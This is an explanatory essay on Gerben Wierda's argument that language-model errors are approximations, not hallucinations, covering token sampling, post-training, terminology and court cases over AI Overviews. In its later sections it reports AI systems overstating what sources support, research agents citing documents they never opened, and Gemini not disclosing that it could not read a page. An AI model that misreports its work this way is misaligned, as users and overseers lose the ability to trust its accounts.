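# Gerben Wierda's argument that language model errors are approximation, not hallucination

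## Wierda's argument, followed through one generated sentence

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that continues text. Some of the fluent answers these models produce are false, and a false or unsupported answer is usually called a "hallucination". Gerben Wierda, a Dutch enterprise architect, thinks the name is misleading. He argues that a model produces true and false statements by the same calculation on the statistics of text, so a false answer is not a malfunction. He calls the output an approximation because it resembles what understanding would have produced, although the model has no understanding.

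Wierda has worked as an enterprise architect for the Dutch judiciary and later for APG, which manages the money of Dutch pension funds, according to his biography at Iasa Global, a professional body for IT architects. Enterprise architects plan how a large organisation's computer systems fit together. He also used to work for BSO/Language Technology, which he describes as a Dutch pioneer of statistical methods. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he called it a dead end in a column for the Dutch trade magazine Computable. On 10 October 2023, he gave a talk at a European conference on enterprise architecture, aimed at people who wanted to know how language model errors come about without studying the engineering. He published the post "The hidden meaning of the errors of ChatGPT (and friends)" on 1 November 2023 and has since restated its thesis in online discussions.

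### From context to token

Wierda began the column with the smartphone keyboard, which offers the three words that most often follow the ones just typed. Anyone who keeps accepting the most likely suggestion gets a sentence that makes sense for a few words at a time but not as a whole. In his Dutch example, the phone offered *tijd* ("time") after *hele* ("whole") because "the whole time" is a common phrase, and then *en* ("and") after *tijd* because "time and inclination" is another. He wrote in Computable that ChatGPT works by the same method with far more data and statistics. He granted that the extra scale produces well-formed sentences that will probably fit the question, but added that this doesn't make them reliable.

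The comparison describes the loop correctly but leaves out most of what happens in each turn. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Wierda argues that explanations that speak of "words" lead people to imagine units with a meaning, while the model operates on pieces that mostly mean nothing by themselves. The model's context at any moment is the text it has to work from, including the prompt, any supplied documents and its own output so far. Its parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine what it calculates from that context. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes parameters that start out random and are corrected when the model wrongly guesses the next token of some text. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. Wierda writes in his column that the most likely word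 combinations come out of a "databank", which is imprecise because the model by itself has no store of sentences to consult, only the parameters.

To continue a text, the program calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the context and starts again. Freethought Blogs' *Let's Bisect an LLM* (2025) divides the work between two independent systems, one that outputs the probabilities and one that settles on a token. Users often get a control for each. The "seed" fixes the sequence of random numbers behind the picking. The "temperature" makes the choice among the candidates more or less even, and it enters where scores become probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

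p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that only three continuations are in play, each a single token, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives these rounded probabilities:

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
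| Canberra | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| Sydney | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At a temperature of 1, someone who asked a hundred times would get the wrong city about 33 times. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens, so the odds of Canberra over Sydney rise from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1. As the temperature approaches zero, Canberra comes up every time.

This is why the usual advice, given in Mistral's documentation page *Temperature*, is to use low temperatures for accuracy and high ones for creativity. The advice works when the most likely token is also the true one. If the first two scores are swapped, so that Sydney has 2 and Canberra 1, always taking the most likely token gives a false answer every time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then cuts Canberra's share from 24 to 12 per cent. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* calls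 the standard advice useful but incomplete, and notes that at a low temperature the model behaves as if it were very confident. The temperature formula produces this confidence whether or not the most likely token is true.

A wrong token can score higher than the right one for ordinary reasons. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* starts from the premise that the internet usually holds the correct answer somewhere, next to conflicting and outdated ones. Melbourne was the seat of Australia's government until 1927, and a model's training text may well include books from before that year.

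Evidence from real models supports this. Models asked for code sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist. In a study quoted in the blog post Ludditus' *AI*, researchers took prompts that had produced such an invention and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented packages, 43 per cent reappeared in all ten runs and 39 per cent never reappeared. An answer needs a probability of about 93 per cent in each draw to have an even chance of appearing in all ten independent draws. The first group must therefore consist largely of falsehoods that the model ranks highest, which more careful drawing would not remove. The second group looks much more like the result of unlucky draws.

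This limits an explanation Wierda himself has given. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once defended hallucinations as part of GPT's strength in creativity, and Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, replied that people can be creative without getting their facts all wrong. Wierda read Altman's remark as a point about mechanism. The model has one mechanism, which operates on tokens, so suppressing false continuations directly at that level would also suppress the variety that makes the text interesting and believable. That trade-off is real for falsehoods that come from the draw, but a falsehood that appears ten times out of ten comes from the scores, and correcting a score doesn't remove any variety worth having.

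### The premises

Wierda has not set the argument out formally, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One process yields every continuation. The model calculates probabilities for the next token from the context, and the software picks one.
2. Each continuation is, in Wierda's phrase, "correct from the viewpoint of token statistics".
3. Readers judge whether the continuation is true. The process itself includes no such judgement.

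Therefore a false continuation is not a failure of the process.

The first premise is close to common ground. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023), published half a year before Wierda's post, describes false outputs as direct consequences of design decisions, not malfunctions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that a hallucination looks like a bug but is "just the LLM doing what it always does" (quoted in Willison 2023). OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats hallucinations as a special case of the errors language models produce in general, with no separate mechanism behind them.

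Some newer products use reasoning models, which write a private draft before the visible answer, generating its tokens in the same loop. Wierda calls this draft another "level of indirection" in the approximation. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) left open whether the draft amounts to reasoning. According to *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026), vendors now steer customers away from temperature and towards a "thinking level", which sets how long the draft may run.

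Wierda makes one technical error in describing transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, as recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads tokens one after another and carries a running summary of fixed size from each step to the next. A transformer has no such summary and relies on self-attention. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that this mechanism represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) based on its context and determines the token's importance. In a text generator, the network compares each token with the ones before it and mixes in information from those it weights most heavily.

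Generation does run in a loop, because each new token joins the context for the next step. This is called "autoregressive" generation, and Wierda uses that word in the same sentence as "recurrent". His first premise depends only on this loop. A recurrent network trained on the same text would also score the candidates and pick one, whether the result was true or false. The difference between the two designs affects how good the approximation can become, because a transformer can draw directly on a name or a number from many pages back, while a recurrent network has it only if its running summary has preserved it. The difference hardly affects whether one process produces both true and false answers.

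Nothing in the loop checks the sentence against a map of Australia, but it is easy to read more than that into the third premise. Wierda goes further and says that the models have no understanding at all. He borrows an image from the Dutch writer Frederik van Eeden, who at the end of the nineteenth century wrote of trying to understand a text by analysing how the ink lies on the paper. ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, has published a similar argument, which goes back to the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues. It holds that a model trained only on signs cannot have a concept of understanding, because meaning lies beyond words and their arrangement.

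The three premises do not establish this, though it may be true. A probability for each token describes only the output of the calculation. The same probabilities could come from a crude tally of neighbouring words or from a calculation that represents countries and their capitals in some usable form.

The argument's main problem is the word "correct" in its second premise. The formula gives every token a probability above zero, so no output can contradict the statistics. By that measure, "Melbourne" is as correct as "Canberra", and so is gibberish. Wierda showed in his 2023 talk that even the grammar goes wrong at a high enough temperature, and he points out that vendors cap the temperature to keep the output convincing. A standard that every output meets cannot distinguish between outputs. The premise is informative only if it applies to the probabilities rather than the single token. If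 a model gives "Sydney" 24 per cent, it makes sense to ask whether that figure is right, and the answer depends on what it should match.

### Three things a model might approximate

It could match the training text, or what an informed person would write, or the truth.

The first stage of training fits the model to the training text. If token i follows a given context in a share q_i of cases, and the model gives it probability p_i, the average penalty is −Σ q_i ln p_i, which is smallest when p_i equals q_i for every token. Suppose, though it is very unlikely, that 67 per cent of the training sentences about Australia's capital named Sydney, 24 per cent Canberra and 9 per cent Melbourne. A model that reproduced those shares would incur a penalty of 0.83. A model that gave Canberra 98 per cent and the other two cities one per cent each would incur 3.50, about four times as much, even though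 Canberra is the correct answer. Abbott makes the same point in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, arguing that developers train these models to produce fluent language and that nobody should expect this to teach them to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones.

An informed person would write "Canberra" regardless of what the rest of the internet said. But what informed people write can still differ from the truth, because they can share the same mistake. For much of the twentieth century, well-informed physicians wrote that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers, until researchers traced the majority of them to a bacterium.

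Wierda's wording moves between these targets. He says that models approximate the results of understanding, and that the approximations can be good or bad. The standard here is the informed person, and "Sydney" is a bad approximation by that standard. He also says that hallucinations are, from the model's side, as "successful" as the approximations that human observers deem correct. This can be true only if the standard is the training text. His argument depends on this second statement, because a false answer already falls short of the standard in the first. His conclusion is therefore that a false output can still match the training text, though few people ask ChatGPT a question to learn how text on the internet usually continues it.

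Even this version fits only widespread misconceptions, where the text itself is wrong and the model reproduces it faithfully, and does not cover inventions. Most prompts of any length occur nowhere in the training text, so there is no share q_i to reproduce, and the model extrapolates from contexts that resemble the new one. The writer in Undark describes false output as an attempt to paper over such gaps in a body of text that cannot span every situation. For example, a package name may come up ten times out of ten even though no programmer ever wrote it. People who write about code refer almost entirely to packages that exist, so a model that gives a non-existent one a probability of 93 per cent or more predicts their text badly. That output is an error by the standard of the training text too, so the second premise is false in this case.

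### What post-training changes

The model described so far has learned only to predict text. ChatGPT went through further training, as a reader pointed out in the comments under Wierda's column in Computable. The reader agreed that more data might not improve ChatGPT but saw many reasons to think that more knowledge would, and described reinforcement learning from human feedback as a method driven by knowledge rather than data. In that method, people rate or compare answers, and developers adjust the model's parameters to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. The reader had also suggested that Wierda was working off the frustrations of a former language technology employee. Wierda responded mildly to the remark about frustration but did not address the training.

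He would have done well to address this later stage, generally called post-training, because it changes what the probabilities ought to match. The model in the earlier example had the wrong order, with Sydney at 2 and Canberra at 1. If raters reward "Canberra" until its score reaches 4, the model produces "Canberra" 87 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time if it always takes the likeliest token. The training text is the same, but the probabilities no longer follow the shares in that text and now follow, in part, what the raters rewarded. That moves the target towards what an informed person would approve. Where developers reward answers by automatic checks, such as running a piece of code or comparing a sum with its known result, the target moves some way towards the truth. Raters can still reward an answer that merely sounds right, and a scoring rule that gives nothing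 for "I don't know" will favour guessing over abstaining.

A sceptical writer in Mind Matters (2025) accepts that post-training has improved language models dramatically, but replies that it only guides them to better answers on prompts already known to go wrong. Nobody can anticipate every question, the writer argues, and the models still do not know what words mean, so developers go on "applying bandages without curing the disease". But every prompt runs through the same parameters, so an adjustment made for one question alters the answers to others, sometimes for the better. The objection would be decisive if each correction affected only its own prompt. How far the improvement spreads has to be measured, and the three premises have no bearing on it.

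They also don't support Wierda's prediction about scale. He wrote in the column that there was no reason to suppose more data would improve ChatGPT, and in a 2023 guest post for Erik J. Larson's Substack that no amount of scaling would solve the fundamental limitations. In the Australian example, the model generates text the same way before and after the raters' work. It scores the possible tokens, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and repeats. If it always picks the most likely token, the share of true answers rises from none before the raters' work to all after it. A process that produces both true and false statements can therefore have almost any error rate, so a prediction that the rate cannot fall needs separate evidence.

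Wierda is right that nothing malfunctions when the model outputs "Sydney". But a weather model can also run without a programming fault and forecast sun on a day of rain, and meteorologists call that an error because they built the model to forecast the weather. Developers who reward true answers have similarly given a language model the task of answering truthfully, and a false answer fails at that task even if the calculation ran without a fault.

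## The exchange over whether "hallucination" is the wrong word

In *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that lawyers were still submitting briefs that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up, and he counted 112 such incidents in a public database. In the comments, Wierda and another reader argued about whether "hallucination" is the right name for what had misled the lawyers. The argument took place in late May 2025 or soon after. Marcus wrote of May as the current month, and the programmer Simon Willison, in *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, found 116 incidents in the same database on 25 May 2025, so Marcus's post probably appeared only days before.

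Wierda objected that the word "hallucination" marks false outputs as abnormal, when in his view they are as "successful" as the true ones. Later in the thread, he wrote that everything a language model generates is a hallucination, and that many of them are "OK-ish".

Taken literally, the two statements conflict. If a hallucination is a false or unsupported output, "Canberra" is not one, and the second statement is wrong. If it is any text generated without a check against the world, "Canberra" is as much a hallucination as "Sydney", but then the word fits and Wierda has no reason to reject it. Both statements are based on the same claim about mechanism, that nothing in the process separates true from false. They differ only on whether to drop the word or apply it to all output. Applying it to all output leaves people without a name for the false answers, and Wierda needs one himself, since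 he refers to "erroneous results" in the same comment.

### Quality for the customer

The other reader agreed that "hallucination" is a poor word but would not accept "successful". The reader argued that people who complain about hallucinations are describing their experience as users, and for them the false answer plainly did not succeed. A less knowledgeable person may take a convincing falsehood for the truth, but many of the falsehoods are obvious. The program succeeded at most in completing a series of probability calculations, which is no use to a customer who cannot inspect them.

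The reader then asked what value the errors have if they are there by design, citing Jerry Weinberg, a writer on software development, and his followers, who define quality as value to someone who matters. For a product on sale, the paying customer matters at least as much as the developer. A company that advertises an accurate source of knowledge but delivers what Wierda had called "mostly true lies" has failed to supply what it advertised, even if the software works as designed.

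This changes the standard for what counts as an error, which now depends on the use, but keeps Wierda's account of the mechanism. The reader granted that randomness can improve fiction. A novelist may welcome an invented court case, but the same invention is an error in a legal brief. Wierda's claim that false outputs are not errors is therefore too broad, and so is the claim that they always are.

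Wierda answered the question about value by pointing to the variety that the random draw gives the text. He added that mostly true output can be worth having because it is cheap, as when a model tutors students for far less than a teacher would cost. The reader replied that somebody would still have to pay for the checking. Wierda's answer shows that the randomness has value, but not that the falsehoods do. They are still defects, even if the process that produces them is worth using.

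### What Altman said

Wierda also cited Sam Altman, who he said had called erroneous results a feature. Altman made the remarks in September 2023, in a conversation with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023) reports him saying that much of the value of these systems is tied to the fact that they hallucinate, because hallucinating goes together with coming up with new ideas. The report does not quote him using the word "feature", which Karpathy used three months later.

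So far Altman supports Wierda in substance. But he then said that people want the systems to be creative when they choose and "factual when you want", and that OpenAI was working on this. Judged by that aim, a false answer to someone who wanted a fact is a failure, which is the other reader's position.

Altman also said that developers could get the models never to say anything they were not completely sure about, though the result would lack the "magic" people like. Wierda read the remarks as a point about mechanism, but Altman was describing abstention here, where a model declines to answer. On Altman's account, the number of false answers is partly a product decision. The same company could decide differently for a legal search tool than for a story generator.

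### The model and the assistant

Karpathy's post of December 2023 begins much like Wierda's second statement. "Hallucination is all LLMs do", he wrote in the passage Willison quotes, and he called the models "dream machines" that users steer with their prompts. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* adds his comparison with a search engine, which never dreams and so can only return what already exists.

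Unlike Wierda, Karpathy then distinguished between a language model and an assistant, which is a product such as ChatGPT that a company builds around a model. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* quotes him conceding that people who complain about hallucinations mean the assistant. He considered hallucination a problem in assistants and listed ways to reduce it, including supplying documents to answer from, comparing several answers to the same question and giving the model access to other software.

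Much of the disagreement under Marcus's post arose because Wierda was talking about the model and the other reader about the product. A case Willison described in December 2024 shows how a product can fail even when its model has done its job. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, gave a plot and a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. The details came from a website where fans make up sequels. Some of Willison's readers objected to the word "hallucination" because the model had correctly summarised the page it was given. He accepted that, but still counted the result as a bug in Google's system, which should have allowed for unreliable pages.

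### Confabulation, bullshit and plain mistakes

Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis have used "confabulation", which the other reader preferred. Psychiatrists use the term for filling a gap in memory with something false that the person believes. It suits an invented court case quite well but suits other false outputs badly, such as the opening example in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024), a paper the reader recommended for its set of terms borrowed from psychology. In that example, ChatGPT was asked for twice the derivative of 3x² and gave 12 instead of 12x. Confabulation also presupposes someone who remembers and believes. Wierda first rejected the word because it singles out false outputs, just as "hallucination" does. He later broadened it, as he had broadened "hallucination", by writing that models confabulate everything, including what turns out to be correct.

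The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" instead in a 2024 paper and defended the word in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American. They use it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: a liar hides the truth, while a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. They argue that Macbeth hallucinates a dagger because his eyesight, which normally shows him the world, has gone wrong, whereas ChatGPT never tries to represent the world. On their view, it is bullshitting even when its output is true.

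"Bullshit" comes closest to what Wierda means, because it covers both true and false output in its ordinary sense. But the term implies indifference to the truth, which fits a person who could have cared better than a program that cannot care. If the indifference is instead a property of the program's design, post-training that rewards true answers removes some of it.

In *What are AI hallucinations?*, Furze argues that the choice of word matters because it affects what remedy people expect. Furze says those who hear "hallucination" will want to show the model real sources, while those who hear "bullshit" will understand that better sources do not change the process. Furze also reports a test of legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. They did substantially better than general chatbots but still gave false or badly sourced answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Real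 sources helped even though the process stayed the same, and neither word would have led people to expect both the improvement and the remaining errors.

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three terms. They draw on conceptual metaphor theory, which studies how people understand one thing in terms of another, and conclude that metaphors taken from the human mind do not help anyone understand why chatbots get facts wrong. In the version published in the journal *Synthese* in 2026, they ask what would be lost if people stopped using such metaphors. Their own phrase, "factual chatbot mistakes", suggests that the loss would be small, since it attributes no perception, memory or attitude to the program. By calling the outputs mistakes, though, they agree with the other reader and disagree with Wierda.

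If "hallucination" were dropped, writers would need another way to distinguish invented material from other errors. Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, complains that the word once meant material made up out of nothing and has become nearly worthless now that people apply it to every error. "Mistake" is also too broad, since it covers both an invented court case and a faithful summary of a false web page, which call for different remedies. "Invention" and "repeated falsehood" would distinguish the two without borrowing a term from psychology.

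Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, agreed that a program has no intentions and so cannot strictly lie, but he used the word anyway because new users needed a warning they would understand at once. He thought a lecture that moved from lying to hallucination to confabulation would lose them. When a lawyer's invented citations first made the news in 2023, Willison hoped the publicity would protect the rest of the profession. Two years later he found 116 cases, 20 of them from that same month. More lawyers were using chatbots by then, so the figures do not show that the warnings had no effect, but the warnings were clearly not enough.

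Another commenter under Marcus's post, a teacher, had noticed something similar. The students already knew that chatbots get things wrong ("one in five math problems" was a common estimate), but they didn't understand why until they heard a short explanation of how chatbots guess the next word. This is only one teacher's impression, but it counts in favor of Wierda's explanation of the mechanism, which people can learn without accepting that a false answer is not an error.

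### Whether "not an error" excuses the maker

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also worry that treating a chatbot as an agent shifts blame away from the people who make and use it. Air Canada tried to shift blame this way after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) cite the case to argue that no company should be able to hide behind "the excuse of faulty AI", since it would be liable for the same inaccuracies if it had hired human writers.

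A German judgment about Google's AI Overviews prompted their article. In January 2026, people who searched for the online bookshop Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" got an overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. It had mixed up the shop's owner, a Munich publishing house, with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and one, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

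On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted the publisher and its subsidiary a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected two other requests, one because the publishers had not shown that it was false to say they worked with a debt collection agency, and the other because the sentence at issue appeared in neither overview. It treated several of the forbidden claims as untrue because Google had the burden of proving them and did not. The court awarded no damages, and it did not hold Google liable for every mistake in an overview. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

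The court's reasoning did not depend on whether the model had malfunctioned. The court asked what an average user would take the text to assert and who controlled the system that composed it. It concluded that the overview was Google's own statement, so the rules that shield search engines from liability for other people's pages did not apply. Google pointed out that the offending text no longer appeared, but the court answered that the overviews vary and that nobody could rule out the algorithms producing the same claims again. Wierda's account of the mechanism would have hurt Google's defence here, because a company that attributes false statements to the normal running of its system admits that they could recur.

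An injunction of this kind does not require fault, but a claim for damages under German law usually does. The absence of a malfunction might help the maker somewhat against such a claim, but less if the maker has known for years that the system produces falsehoods.

Other courts may rule differently. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat AI Overviews as Google's own commercial communication, in a trademark dispute about cheap imitations of branded perfumes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) interprets the two decisions as reflecting different views of what a search engine does. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) treats them as compatible, because every statement in the Berlin case had a link to a matching search result.

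Google also argued in its defence in Munich that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI text blindly, which is roughly what Wierda wants them to learn. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not generally remove liability for it, and that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, in which the overviews answered correctly 91 per cent of the time. The linked pages did not support 56 per cent of those correct answers, so following the links would often have failed to confirm them.

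## The pension paper that ChatGPT shortened

In May 2024 Wierda wrote a summary of a 50-page Dutch paper on the governance of pension funds and compared it with one from ChatGPT. The paper came from Netspar, a Dutch research network for pensions and ageing, and Wierda knew the subject from his work at APG. A summary is a useful test of his argument because the document contains all the facts the model needs, and the model only has to pick out the parts that matter.

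In *De governance van pensioenfondsen vanaf de stelselwijziging*, Maatman, Melis and colleagues (2024) ask how Dutch pension funds should be run now that a new law has moved nearly all the financial risk to their members. They propose an elected council of stakeholders to replace two existing bodies. The council would appoint the people who run and supervise a fund, mostly from nominations by employers and employees, and could dismiss any of them or ask a court to investigate the fund. ChatGPT's summary left out this proposal, which Wierda put at about a quarter of the main text. The chapter that sets it out fills eight of about 41 pages, which is closer to a fifth, but a summary should still mention it.

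ChatGPT also reversed a point about regulation. Maatman and colleagues argue that a focus on compliance is expensive, stifles innovation and leads people to follow rules instead of using their judgement. They would prefer funds to strengthen their own organisations. The mistake is easy to make, because the introduction mentions stricter supervision as a possible remedy and the objection comes ten pages later. Maatman and colleagues also want the law to define the task of each body within a fund, so someone skimming the paper could mistake it for a plea for more rules.

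### How much the omission mattered

*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system for finding gaps in summaries of hospital records. The paper separates the question of whether a source sentence belongs in the summary from whether the summary covers it. ChatGPT's summary of the pension paper clearly left out the council, but Wierda was the only judge of whether the council belonged there, and he had written the competing summary himself.

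Netspar (2024) published the researchers' own one-page summary under the same title. It lists the new council and its powers as one of five main findings, so the omission was serious. But the page's "core message" for the pension sector does not mention the council. The message is that the new pension contracts are more complex to carry out and that funds need stronger organisations. A summary built around those two points would have included what the researchers most wanted pension funds to hear but missed their main proposal.

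### Parameters and context

Wierda also drew on a second Netspar paper, on EU pension regulation, and a trial with Google's chatbot Gemini to explain what had happened. He argues that the parameters and the context both shape a summary. When the training text covers a subject well, the parameters dominate, and the summary drifts towards what people usually write about it. Otherwise the model follows the document but only shortens it. Wierda distinguishes shortening a text, which keeps a little of everything, from summarising it, which means finding the point the rest leads up to and, he says, requires understanding. The blogger Werdmuller (2024) quoted the conclusion in its original, general form, "ChatGPT doesn't summarise", in *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*.

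The model cannot use the document at all without its parameters, so it is misleading to treat the two influences as competing for a fixed share of the output. The output can, however, be more or less sensitive to changes in the document. Anyone could test this by rewriting the pension paper so that the council had no power to dismiss board members, and then checking whether the summary changed too.

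The trial with Gemini turned out to be a rough version of that test. In September 2024 Wierda corrected his post to say that Gemini had not read the live web page he wanted summarised, and that it did well once he gave it the text. Without the page, the model could draw only on its parameters and the wording of his request, so the poor result is weak evidence of how well it summarises. The product was at fault for not reporting that it could not read the page. The good result is a single case, but it counts against the idea that a language model can only shorten text. Wierda also narrowed his general statement about ChatGPT to what he had found in his own test.

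### Whether 35 sentences outweigh one

Wierda also offered a reason why a key sentence would get lost. In a passage where 35 minor sentences surround the one that matters, he argued, the 35 outweigh it in the model's attention. Attention does not work by volume alone. The network calculates a relevance score s_j for each item j in the context, based on its content, and turns the scores into weights:

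a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

This has the same form as the temperature formula with T = 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sentence is one item and that the 35 minor sentences all score 0. (Real networks weight tokens, many times in every layer.) If the key sentence also scores 0, it gets one thirty-sixth of the weight, or 3 per cent. With a score of 2 it gets 17 per cent, with 3.6 about half, and with 5 it gets 81 per cent. Doubling the number of minor sentences to 70 raises the score needed for half the weight only slightly, to about 4.2.

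So one sentence can outweigh 35, depending on what the network learned in training to treat as relevant. That can differ between models, and Wierda's evidence is one person's judgment of how chatbots from 2024 handled a few documents.

### What larger studies measured

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a large test of "shortening". It compared summaries by people with those of five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five collections of documents ranging from Chinese fiction to EU law. In every collection, the models followed the order of the source more closely and compressed it less than people did. Raters also scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale.

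The tendency Wierda described also appears in these models, which are two years newer, but it is a matter of degree. The raters preferred the human summary in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons, so at the lower end they preferred the model's about one time in three. Earlier models had done about as well in a narrower field. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared an expert's summary with those of three models, including GPT-4o, and preferred the expert's 52 per cent of the time. If models could only shorten text, readers should not prefer their summaries to human ones this often.

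A more alarming figure comes from a study of almost 5,000 summaries by ten models. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. The study itself measured something narrower. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted conclusions worded more broadly than in the original. They looked for three changes:

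- a claim about the people studied became a claim about a whole category;
- a result in the past tense moved into the present;
- a description became a recommendation.

In one of their examples, a paper found that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and the summary changed this to "is associated". They count the change of tense as an overgeneralisation, although few readers would call the summary false.

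The 73 per cent figure comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, with one prompt. Of the 100 medical abstracts it received, 20 already had a broad conclusion, compared with 93 of its summaries. For the Claude models, the difference between abstracts and summaries ranged from −1 to 20 percentage points. The comparison with people is more informative than the maximum. In summaries of full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for three of the chatbots as for the experts who write for the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*.

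In Wierda's test, ChatGPT left out the pension paper's main proposal. The summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied generally kept the main finding but left out its limits. Both faults can come from cutting words without judging their importance, but a reader who has learned to look for one may still miss the other.

The press team of *Science*, a journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), ran a test closer to Wierda's own. For about a year, the team had ChatGPT Plus summarise papers it had already covered. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, says in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that it included about 64 papers, that the prompts hardly changed, and that no reasoning models were used. The team's writers rated whether each summary could run alongside their own, and the mean score was 2.26 out of 5.

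The ratings were not blind, and the writers were comparing the program with their own work when people wondered whether it would replace them. Eisenstadt defends the choice in Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*. She says only someone who knows the paper will notice that a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. She also found that ChatGPT did well on review articles, in which a person has already interpreted the research, but dealt with only one study when it had to cover two together. Both observations fit Wierda's distinction. A review states its main points outright, so a shortened version is likely to keep them, while a joint summary of two studies needs a theme that neither states.

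Newer systems still overstate what their sources support. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined seven systems that search for documents and write long reports from them. They used a language model to score each conclusion from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond the cited documents. On every system and set of questions, at least 22 per cent of conclusions scored 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading. For Claude Opus 5.5 the share was around half. A human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the scoring model's flags, so the true rates may be lower. Writing a report from many sources is also harder than summarising one paper.

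Like Gemini, which did not read the web page, two models that Singha Roy and colleagues tested opened few of the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, and both worked mainly from search results. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced it nearly as much. Asking only for accuracy can even do harm. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled.

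### Good language as a reason to trust

Wierda argues that readers take good language as a sign of trustworthy content. This is sensible with human writers, since someone who writes clearly about pension law has usually studied it, but the connection is much weaker with a language model. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters found the GPT and Claude summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points more coherent than the human ones, but less faithful to the source.

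There is some evidence that plain wording affects trust as well as understanding. *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, written by a researcher for the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, describes experiments with GPT-4 summaries that used simpler words than the scientists' own. Readers understood the GPT-4 summaries better and also thought better of the scientists. The result concerns trust in the researchers, not in the summaries, so it supports Wierda only indirectly.

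### What a check costs

Wierda thinks cheap but unreliable text can be worth having. Whether it is depends on how much time errors waste and how long they take to find. Suppose a draft saves 40 minutes and checking it takes 25. An error that nobody notices wastes 300 minutes later, and one that the check catches takes 20 to repair. If the check catches every error, and p is the share of drafts with an error, the average time saved per draft is 40 − 300p minutes without a check and 15 − 20p with one.

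| Drafts with an error | Gain unchecked | Gain checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 5% | 25 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2% | 34 minutes | about 15 minutes |

The check always takes 25 minutes, but it saves time only when there is an error. Below an error rate of about 9 per cent, checking takes more time than it saves. At 2 per cent, a user would check 50 drafts to find one error, which takes almost 21 hours. Most people would give up well before then, which would be reasonable on these figures.

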